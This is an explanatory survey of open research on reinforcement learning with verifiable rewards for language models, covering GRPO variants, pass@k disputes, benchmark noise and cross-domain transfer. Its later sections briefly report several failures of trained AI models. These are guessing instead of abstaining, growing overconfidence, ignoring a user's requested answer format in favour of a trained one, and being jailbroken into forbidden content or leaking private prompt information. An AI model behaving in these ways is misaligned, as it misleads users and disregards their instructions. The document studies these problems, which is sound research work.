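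Searching a model's training data is a more reliable way to check whether a benchmark has leaked than training the model with random rewards. Mao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on problems that no model could have seen, but most of their runs on the same checkpoints gained little, so neither result is conclusive. Olmo 3's training text is open, so anyone who doubts a result can search it for the problem.

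## The questions that became cheap to ask, and how reliable the answers were

Once groups shared a base model, a problem set and a checker, a researcher could test an idea by changing one part of the setup and running it again. Many researchers changed a term in GRPO or the choice of training problems. Others compared published models with their base models, without training anything new. Researchers got answers quickly, but the benchmarks were often too small to support them.

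### Changing one term of GRPO

ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) starts from a plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B that reached 30 per cent on AIME 2024. The researchers then added five changes, one after another:

| Change added | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
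| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of its answer | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong, because they give GRPO no signal, and keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without it, each update would have fewer useful problems as the model improved and all-correct groups became more common.

The eight-point gain credited to dynamic sampling is uncertain because each row appears to describe one run, and adding the changes in a different order might have divided the total gain differently. Three of the five changes also raised the score by less than solving one more AIME problem would.

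Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six algorithms under the same conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. The base model scored 10.2 per cent, and the trained models scored between 23.8 and 28.1 per cent. DAPO reached 26.5 and GRPO 25.1, although DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch. At least in a short run, training with any of the algorithms mattered much more than the choice between them, though rankings can change with more compute.

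Liu and colleagues, who had also studied Qwen's prompt templates, introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They noticed that GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, a 1,000-token version receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token, and a 4,000-token version only 0.000145. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu and colleagues argued that this could explain some of the growth in answer length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning in R1-Zero. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy did not fall. Their main run took 27 hours on eight A100s, or 216 GPU-hours.

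Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what that does. If k of a group's G rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

They proved that the size of GRPO's update for a problem is proportional to σ, and that of Dr. GRPO's to σ². With eight rollouts, σ is 0.33 when one is correct and 0.50 when four are. The update for the evenly split group is therefore 1.5 times as large under GRPO and 2.3 times as large under Dr. GRPO. Dynamic sampling removes groups where σ is zero. Bay and Yearick used the solve rates published with Big-Math to estimate that it would remove 44 per cent of groups of eight.

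The variants thus differ mainly in how they weight easy and hard problems, so small differences in their final scores are unsurprising. Researchers were still introducing variants in August 2026, when *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modified DAPO to give more weight to hard problems.

### Choosing the training problems

Changing the data was as easy as changing the algorithm. *LIMR* (2025) selected 1,389 problems from a pool of 8,523, and training on them matched or beat training on the whole pool. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the method keeps problems whose rewards change during training in a pattern that matches the model's overall learning. This requires reward records from a training run on the pool, so the selection saves computation only in later runs.

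The result is believable, but it is weaker evidence for the selection method than it seems. LIMR started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a smaller model in the same family had done as well with one training problem as with 1,209. If almost any data brings out what the model can already do, a sixth of the pool should be enough when chosen well and might be enough even when chosen badly.

### Whether training adds abilities

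The most disputed question was whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Pass@1 cannot distinguish the two. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time would probably solve it at least once in a few hundred attempts, so a rise to 50 per cent after training can look like a new skill when it isn't one.

Yue and colleagues therefore compared pass@k before and after training, for k up to 1,024. Most of their mathematics models were public checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero (Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO model) and DAPO, so they could generate answers from these without training them. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of AIME's 30 problems takes 30,720 rollouts per model, a twentieth of the 614,400 used in the training run described earlier. They tested each base model and its trained version with the same prompt,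 a limit of 16,384 tokens and no worked examples.

The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each problem in a test on 1 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. If training raises the success rate to 50 per cent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 25 per cent while pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

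The real changes were milder. These are the results of one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using the Omni-MATH problems from the algorithm comparison:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

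Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. During the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Most of the loss of coverage therefore came from continuing to train on the same 2,000 problems. In the comparison of algorithms, three of the six ended with a test pass@256 slightly above the base model's, so training does not always reduce coverage.

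Models also solve mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems at least once and its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, a trained coding model solved one problem that its starting checkpoint had missed and missed four that the checkpoint had solved.

DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the base model at every k, so pass@k can reveal a wider range of abilities when there is one. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation brings in new ways of reasoning from the teacher, whereas current RLVR stays within what the base model can already produce.

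### Requiring correct reasoning

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. A program that picked one of AIME's 1,000 possible answers at random 1,024 times would hit the right one with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

It would "solve" almost two-thirds of the exam. A base model does not guess uniformly, but its answers vary more than a trained model's, so it is more likely to reach a correct answer by chance.

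Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem. They removed AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, then read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest of the remaining 18. The base model solved seven of these. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The trained model solved six, four of them with correct reasoning. This suggests the base model was not merely guessing, although the sample is tiny.

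Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with ByteDance's DAPO model and used an 8-billion-parameter distilled model to judge the reasoning. They ran the judge on each solution several times and calculated results under three standards for correct reasoning: at least one favourable verdict, a majority of favourable verdicts, or all verdicts favourable.

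The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which the base model could not have seen in pretraining. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and an AMC test, because the base model soon found correct solutions to most problems. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers, unlike DAPO's math problems, which have whole-number answers.

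Wen and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If p is 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, correct reasoning has an average advantage of about +1.42 and flawed reasoning about −0.16. GRPO therefore reinforces correct reasoning as long as α is greater than β, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

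The formula explains why correct reasoning becomes more common, which Yue and colleagues do not dispute. But GRPO can only strengthen solutions that appear among the rollouts, so the formula does not show that a model acquires reasoning it could never have produced.

The experiment is a stronger challenge, but its result depends on the judge. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, the base model benefits at large k, where one mistaken verdict is enough to count a problem as solved, so a gap that remains despite such errors is convincing. But if the judge tends to reject untidy or incomplete solutions, it will underrate the base model, and repeating the judgments will not correct a consistent bias. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand and acknowledged that they had tested few trained models and only mathematics.

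No finite number of samples can prove that a base model lacks an ability. A solution with a probability of one in 100,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. If training raised that probability to 10 per cent, the solution would look new in every practical test, even though the base model could in principle have written it. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to use the model, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether reinforcement learning can keep improving a model without help from a stronger teacher.

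The answer may be different with longer or broader training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, whose developers reported that their trained model found solutions that they could not get by sampling from the starting model. They reported the largest gains where the starting model was weakest. Wen and colleagues cite Nvidia's AceReason, which kept its lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench as k rose to 1,024. The dispute continued into June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that RLVR can go beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum.

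The evidence from short runs on Qwen2.5 best fits Yue and colleagues' account that training mostly increases the frequency of solutions the base model can already produce. Wen and colleagues give good reason to think that correct reasoning, as well as correct answers, becomes more frequent. Neither study shows that RLVR in general is limited to what the base model can do.

### What 30 problems can show

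Many of these comparisons rested on AIME. If a model answers each of n problems once and has an accuracy of p, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

At 30 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 8.4 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 46 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 525 problems.

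Averaging repeated attempts removes only part of this error. With m answers per problem,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{problems}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{nm}$$

The first term depends on how much the model's success rate varies from problem to problem, and m does not appear in it. Suppose a model solves six problems 90 per cent of the time, another six 60 per cent of the time, and the other 18 never. Its accuracy is 30 per cent, V_problems is 0.144 and V_answers is 0.066:

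| Answers per problem | Error from the answers alone (points) | Total standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.9 |

The middle column is the right one for claims about those 30 problems, but claims about contest mathematics in general require the last column, because another year's exam might suit the model better or worse.

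Comparing two models on the same exam removes some of this error, since a hard problem is usually hard for both. But training can help with one type of problem and not another, and 30 problems are too few for those differences to average out. *DAPO* reports 50 per cent against DeepSeek's 47 on the same base model, a lead of about one problem. The rise from 30 to 50 per cent is much more convincing.

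### Measuring the same models again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores changed for reasons unrelated to training. They ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, and AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also changed scores by up to 15 points across their three benchmarks. Running the same Open-RS model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

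They then retested published models with one evaluation program, the same type of GPU, and sampling settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs for AIME. Tu and colleagues did a similar exercise with 32 answers per problem, matching the sampling budget, prompts and checker. These are the AIME 2024 scores from the original projects and from the two retests:

| Model | Reported (%) | Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) | Tu and colleagues (%) |
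|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, 1.5B | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | 43.3 | 28.0 | – |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| STILL-3, 1.5B | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | 48.1 | – | 45.6 |
| Polaris, 7B | 72.6 | – | 66.5 |
| AceReason, 14B | 78.6 | – | 77.3 |
| DAPO, 32B | 50.0 | – | 51.6 |

The two teams' results differ by about one problem or less for the three models they both tested, so it's unlikely that an unusual setting in one retest caused the lower scores.

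Open-RS3's score fell the furthest. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, it scored one point more than its starting checkpoint, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, which scored 28.7 per cent. DeepScaleR, trained from the same checkpoint, scored over eight points more than the checkpoint. It also outscored the checkpoint on AIME 2025, by 30.3 to 22.3 per cent, and was the only model trained from it that they judged to have improved robustly across benchmarks.

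A likely cause of Oat-Zero's drop is how its developers had tested it. They generated one answer to each of the 30 problems, always choosing the most probable next token, and 13 were correct. Ten randomly sampled runs averaged 8.4 correct answers. *DAPO* had already averaged its score over 32 attempts per problem, and that score held up.

Training base models produced real gains. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent on MATH-500, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. But on AIME 2025, Oat-Zero scored 8.8 per cent and its base model 8.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw this pattern in several models and called it overfitting. Contamination of the older tests would also produce it, and AIME 2025, with only 30 problems, is too small to convincingly rule out a gain.

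They found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions gave larger and more consistent improvements than RLVR. OpenThinker, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 30.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and 26.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for its starting checkpoint. But OpenThinker learned from R1's complete solutions, while RLVR provides only final answers, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning makes better use of the same information.

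Tu and colleagues warn that some gaps in their comparison mix different measures, such as a single run and an average of 64 runs, and they present the comparison as evidence of how sensitive the scores are. The differences went both ways, with ProRL's model scoring 6.4 points higher than reported on an AMC test and 8.7 points lower on Minerva. A lower score in a retest therefore need not mean that the original developers exaggerated. A separate audit had found that several papers also understated the untrained model's score, which inflates the gain from training.

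### What the shared setup made possible

These corrections to inflated scores were only practical because so many groups had used the same models and tests. Open-RS and Oat-Zero appeared in March 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues published their retests in April. The retesters could download the trained models and run them on standard problems without rebuilding anyone's training system.

Using the same base model also made results from different groups comparable. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that different groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, LIMR scored 76.5 per cent, SimpleRL-Zoo 76.9 and Oat-Zero 79.4. LIMR was trained on 1,389 problems and SimpleRL-Zoo on about 8,000, so an outsider could see that the smaller set had done about as well without relying on LIMR's own comparison.

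Full replication was feasible, but it took a lot of compute for a large model. Wen and colleagues reran DAPO with its published code and data on 32 GPUs for over two weeks (more than 10,750 GPU-hours). They reached about 44 per cent on AIME 2024 rather than the reported 50, and another group's attempt gave a matching result. The two independent reruns therefore confirmed most of the improvement, but the last few points were harder to reproduce.

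By 2026 there were enough public checkpoints to study RLVR itself across many runs. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (October 2026), Duan compared 18 training runs, eight starting from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distillation and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sixteen were public models from many groups, and Duan trained the other two. The test pool had up to 1,532 competition problems, far more than AIME, and Duan sampled each trained model 64 times per problem.

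The analysis focused on problems that the starting model solved sometimes, but in less than about 10 per cent of attempts. Duan measured how much each run improved on each problem, split each starting model's runs in half, and checked whether the average gains in one half matched those in the other. Duan counted runs with a common ancestor as one family, which left five independent runs from the distilled model and eight from Qwen2.5-Math.

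The average gains agreed closely, so different groups, using different algorithms and datasets, had mostly improved performance on the same problems. Duan estimated from this agreement that a perfect predictor of the shared pattern would correlate at about 0.9 with the average gains for both starting models. The figure was almost the same on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions.

Individual runs agreed much less. The shared pattern accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in a single run's gains from the distilled model and 36 per cent from Qwen2.5-Math. Random variation in the answers explained only 5 to 7 per cent, so most of the rest was specific to the run. Averaging makes the shared part stand out. If r is the share that runs have in common, the reliability of an average of N runs is

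$$R = \frac{Nr}{1+(N-1)r}$$

For eight runs with r at 0.36, R is 0.82, and its square root is the correlation of 0.9. A single paper's list of improved problems therefore predicts poorly what the next run will improve, but the average over several papers predicts it well.

Duan also tested whether simpler information could predict the gains. The starting model's success rate on a problem, which many teams use to choose training data, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the average gain for the distilled model and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Math. Another group's trained checkpoint predicted the gains from a new run better than the best measure of the starting model did, with correlations of 0.52 versus 0.36 for the distilled model and 0.34 versus 0.17 for Qwen2.5-Math. A researcher who uses a popular starting model can therefore test someone else's checkpoint to get a useful forecast before training.

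The forecast does not carry over well to another model. Across 152 problems that both starting models sometimes solved, their average gains had a correlation of just 0.25, although both were 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. When many groups find that RLVR improves the same problems on one starting model, the finding is reliable for that model but much less informative about which problems RLVR would improve on another.

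## The questions that were left open

Most open RLVR groups both trained and tested their models on mathematics, so they could not tell whether the training helped with other subjects or damaged other abilities. They also learned little about long tasks, languages other than English, or mixing reasoning with ordinary conversation.

Some researchers complained about this early on. In Interconnects' mid-2025 *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, Taylor, who had worked on reasoning for Llama at Meta, called most open reasoning research since R1 unhelpful. Taylor's main complaint was that groups had too little compute, and that a group that trains a weak model for a few steps can't tell which changes would matter in a larger run. Taylor also thought researchers focused far too much on math and code, and that people who built other training tasks tended to choose puzzles and games instead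 of asking which new abilities they wanted a model to have.

Taylor still defended mathematics as a starting point because it was easy to verify and there were few good open datasets for anything else. Taylor also thought the claim that reasoning models failed to generalise was "greatly overstated", since a model that learns to check its work and consider alternatives should do better at many tasks. But Taylor's example was OpenAI, which had broadened its training beyond mathematics and puzzles. A small open model trained only on contest problems might not benefit in the same way.

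### Whether mathematics helps with other subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting checkpoints on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, while one 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other subjects.

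Each team had used its own settings, so Hu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one area at a time. Training on mathematics improved results in code and vice versa, but neither reliably improved results in subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they changed the algorithm, trained for longer or started from a small Llama model.

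Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, were more optimistic. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems and nothing else. One learned from the final answers through GRPO, and the other imitated solutions written by Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Base model (%) | After imitation (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
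| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage, asked as a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Imitation raised the model's AIME score almost as much as GRPO did, but lowered its IFEval score by 27 points. GRPO raised every score in the table. In an audit of more than 20 public models, Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better than fine-tuning did.

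The size of the benefit is less certain. To measure transfer, they divided a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{Transfer} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean of } (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})/R_{\text{before}} \text{ on other tests}}{\text{the same mean on mathematics tests}}$$

The GRPO model scored 29 on four tests that need little reasoning. But its CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2 per cent, a relative gain of 182 per cent, which accounts for 88 per cent of the combined gain on those tests. A capable base model that scores 10 per cent on CoQA may be failing to answer in the expected format. The same problem may also explain the results on ACPBench, where scores rose by more than 54 points with either kind of training.

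The two studies may disagree because Hu and colleagues looked for models that could already follow basic instructions before reinforcement learning, so those models had less to gain from learning how to answer.

### Training on six subjects

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a dataset of 92,000 problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and 32B on 3,000 problems from each subject separately, then on all 18,000 together.

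Qwen improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another subject. It improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen had seen a great deal of the first three subjects in pretraining, so almost any training could draw out that knowledge. Training on a mix of subjects matched or beat training on each subject alone.

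The familiar growth in answer length appeared in mathematics and science, but answers became shorter in code, logic and tables.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar split in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. These are the gains in percentage points between the first and last training steps:

| Training subject | MATH-500 | GPQA | Logic test | Puzzle test |
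|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Training on them improved MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. As with spurious rewards, much of the improvement probably came from ability Qwen already had.

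GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing should score about 25 per cent. The untrained model scored between 8 and 11 per cent, and mathematics training raised this to 19.6 per cent. A model that scores below chance is probably giving many answers that the grader cannot read, so the gain is weak evidence that the model learned any science from the mathematics training.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3 per cent on MATH-500 and 40.8 per cent on GPQA. In the reverse order it scored 77.8 and 25.4 per cent, with science back at about chance. Training on a mix of mathematics, science and logic avoided most of this interference. The mixed model came within about two points of the mathematics specialist in mathematics and beat the science and logic specialists in their own subjects. Yang and colleagues used only one model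 because of limited compute, so the same order may or may not suit other models.

### When mathematics hurts

The effect of mathematics training on programming is less clear. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 DeepScaleR mathematics problems and tested it on two sets of short Python exercises. Its score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 per cent on HumanEval but fell from 64.8 to 39.2 per cent on MBPP. Training on the Countdown number game instead cut the HumanEval score to 23.8 per cent. When they combined the two sets of training problems, both programming scores stayed within four points of the base model's.

 

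Li and colleagues concluded that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and often harms coding. But two similar coding tests, MBPP and HumanEval, gave opposite results, which suggests the simpler explanation that the training changed how the model lays out its code more than how well it can program. MBPP's prompt contained three worked examples and HumanEval's contained none, so a model that had stopped copying the layout of examples would lose points only on MBPP. Li and colleagues blame inconsistent formatting for some of the drops in mathematics scores after training on code.

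Broader training also came with weaker results in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on all of Guru, and it averaged 43.3 per cent on 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4 for the best of three earlier models from the same base. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, it scored 39.4 and the others scored 1.0 or less. But it scored 77.3 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 87.0 for the SimpleRL model. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, Guru's scored 34.9 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 47.5 for Open-Reasoner-Zero's. A team that wanted to lead on AIME therefore had a reason to stay with mathematics.

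Guru also provides evidence on whether RLVR gives models new abilities. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version when each had 64 attempts per problem, as Yue and colleagues had found elsewhere. On Zebra puzzles the trained models stayed ahead, which suggests that the answer depends on how much the base model was already trained on a subject.

The main obstacle to training on other subjects was the difficulty of checking answers automatically. Cheng and colleagues identify the shortage of reliable rewards and prepared data as the bottleneck, and their filtering and sampling reduced 232,000 science questions to 3,600. Testing a mathematics model on other subjects required no new rewards or training, so convention is the more likely reason few teams did it, though this is an inference.

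### How much of the transfer is formatting

Graders usually use a short program, called an extractor, to find the answer in a model's text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) asked how much of the apparent transfer came from models learning to put answers where extractors can find them. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its SimpleRL-Zoo version put the letter B in a LaTeX box. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only boxed text gave credit only to the second.

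Lyu scored the same saved answers to 500 school science questions with several extractors:

| Where the extractor looks | Apparent gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the last box | 30.6 |
| In a box or an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's own) | 9.8 |
| In a box first, then for letters in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's) | 1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons, covering four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so about 82 per cent of the reported gain came from formatting. The figure was 77 per cent when language models, rather than extractors, read a sample of the answers.

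The result did not extend to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO, the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse. Formatting accounted for about 2 per cent of that pair's gain (confidence interval −18.5 to 19.9 per cent). The 32-billion-parameter base model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu also generated new answers with new prompts, so the 82 per cent figure does not apply directly to any published score.

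Among the transfer results, comparisons between a trained model and its untrained base are the most vulnerable to this problem. Comparisons between two trained models are less vulnerable because both have had a chance to learn the format. The finding that logic improves mainly with logic training is therefore more reliable than the finding that mathematics training improves a base model's science score.

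### Overconfidence and guessing

Ordinary RLVR gives both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a reward of zero. Guessing can only raise the expected reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to abstain.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepScaleR and measured how its confidence changed. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024, estimated from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To measure overconfidence, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in the groups where confidence was higher. This gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was there before training.

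Tu and colleagues describe overconfidence as part of an "RLVR tax", but their own test of factual questions puts much of the blame elsewhere. The calibration error in the last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
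| Distilled from R1 | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement-learning model, 32B | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

Among the Qwen models, the distilled model already showed nearly all of the drop in unanswered questions. The 14-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. R1 answered more questions than V3 and was better calibrated, but its training included fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

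Changing the reward can reduce the damage. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer and trained those tokens with a separate reward. Across five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with accuracy about equal to GRPO's. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a Granite model and a Qwen model and found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced false answers without a severe loss of accuracy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as straightforward to teach a model to refuse unanswerable questions, but warns that models can also avoid false statements by saying less.

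Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how large such a reward can be. Suppose a correct answer earns r, "I don't know" earns b, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p earns more on average by answering when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered about 70 per cent of its primary-school problems correctly. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a reward above about 0.70 for abstaining should push the model towards never answering. Tests of this rule covered seven settings, including two in which a model had to either declare a program correct or prove it faulty with an example. No run whose success rate on the checked response began above the rule's threshold ended with the model always choosing the unchecked one. Some runs that began slightly below the threshold also avoided this outcome, because training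 raised the success rate in time.

Setting the reward for finding faults too high caused the opposite error. When pr/b was 3, the two code models, one from Qwen and one from Microsoft's Phi family, called about half of the correct programs faulty.

None of these remedies needed an expensive checker or a special base model. Math benchmarks also give no credit for abstaining, so teams had little reason to measure it. Convention therefore seems the best explanation for the neglect, though this is again an inference.

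### Following instructions and staying safe

Huan and colleagues found that GRPO left IFEval scores intact, but a model can keep its general ability to follow instructions and still ignore a request that conflicts with its training. Chang, Zhang and Wu trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to box its answers to GSM8K problems, then asked it to write the answer after four hash marks instead (*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, 2026). The original model had complied 95 per cent of the time. After 100 training steps, compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and nearly all the failures used a box. In the fifth run, compliance rose by 2.5 points.

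A team that tested only with boxed answers would have missed this, and a team that trained only once could have too, because the five runs differed only in their random seeds. The checker is directly involved, since it rewards an answer only in a format it can parse. Tu and colleagues cite work on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, in which RLVR improved instruction-following when the reward covered it.

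The evidence on safety is thinner. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which attackers often got reasoning models to produce forbidden content, and succeeded more often with more attempts. Long reasoning can also reveal private information from a prompt. These studies mostly concern reasoning models in general and do not isolate the effect of RLVR. Many replicators started from base models without safety training, so they had no earlier safe behaviour to compare with. A proper test would start from a safety-trained model and measure its refusals before and after mathematics training.

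### Long tasks with tools

In a mathematics rollout, the model gives one answer, which is checked once. In a task with tools, the model acts, reads the result and acts again, perhaps dozens of times, and often receives a single reward at the end that has to cover every decision. The training software has to run the environment as well as the model.

Such attempts take a lot of compute, and the model may learn nothing from many of them. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld's simulated chores, 49 per cent of the recorded GRPO updates were zero, compared with 43 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. Their single-rollout method had no zero updates and trained the larger model 2.3 times as fast, but GRPO achieved a higher success rate.

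Methods designed for mathematics may also work poorly on these tasks. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. GRPO gives a rollout that finds the answer with one good query the same advantage as one that reaches it by luck after several useless searches. They point out that researchers developed and tested most GRPO variants on open-answer mathematics, where a correct guess is unlikely.

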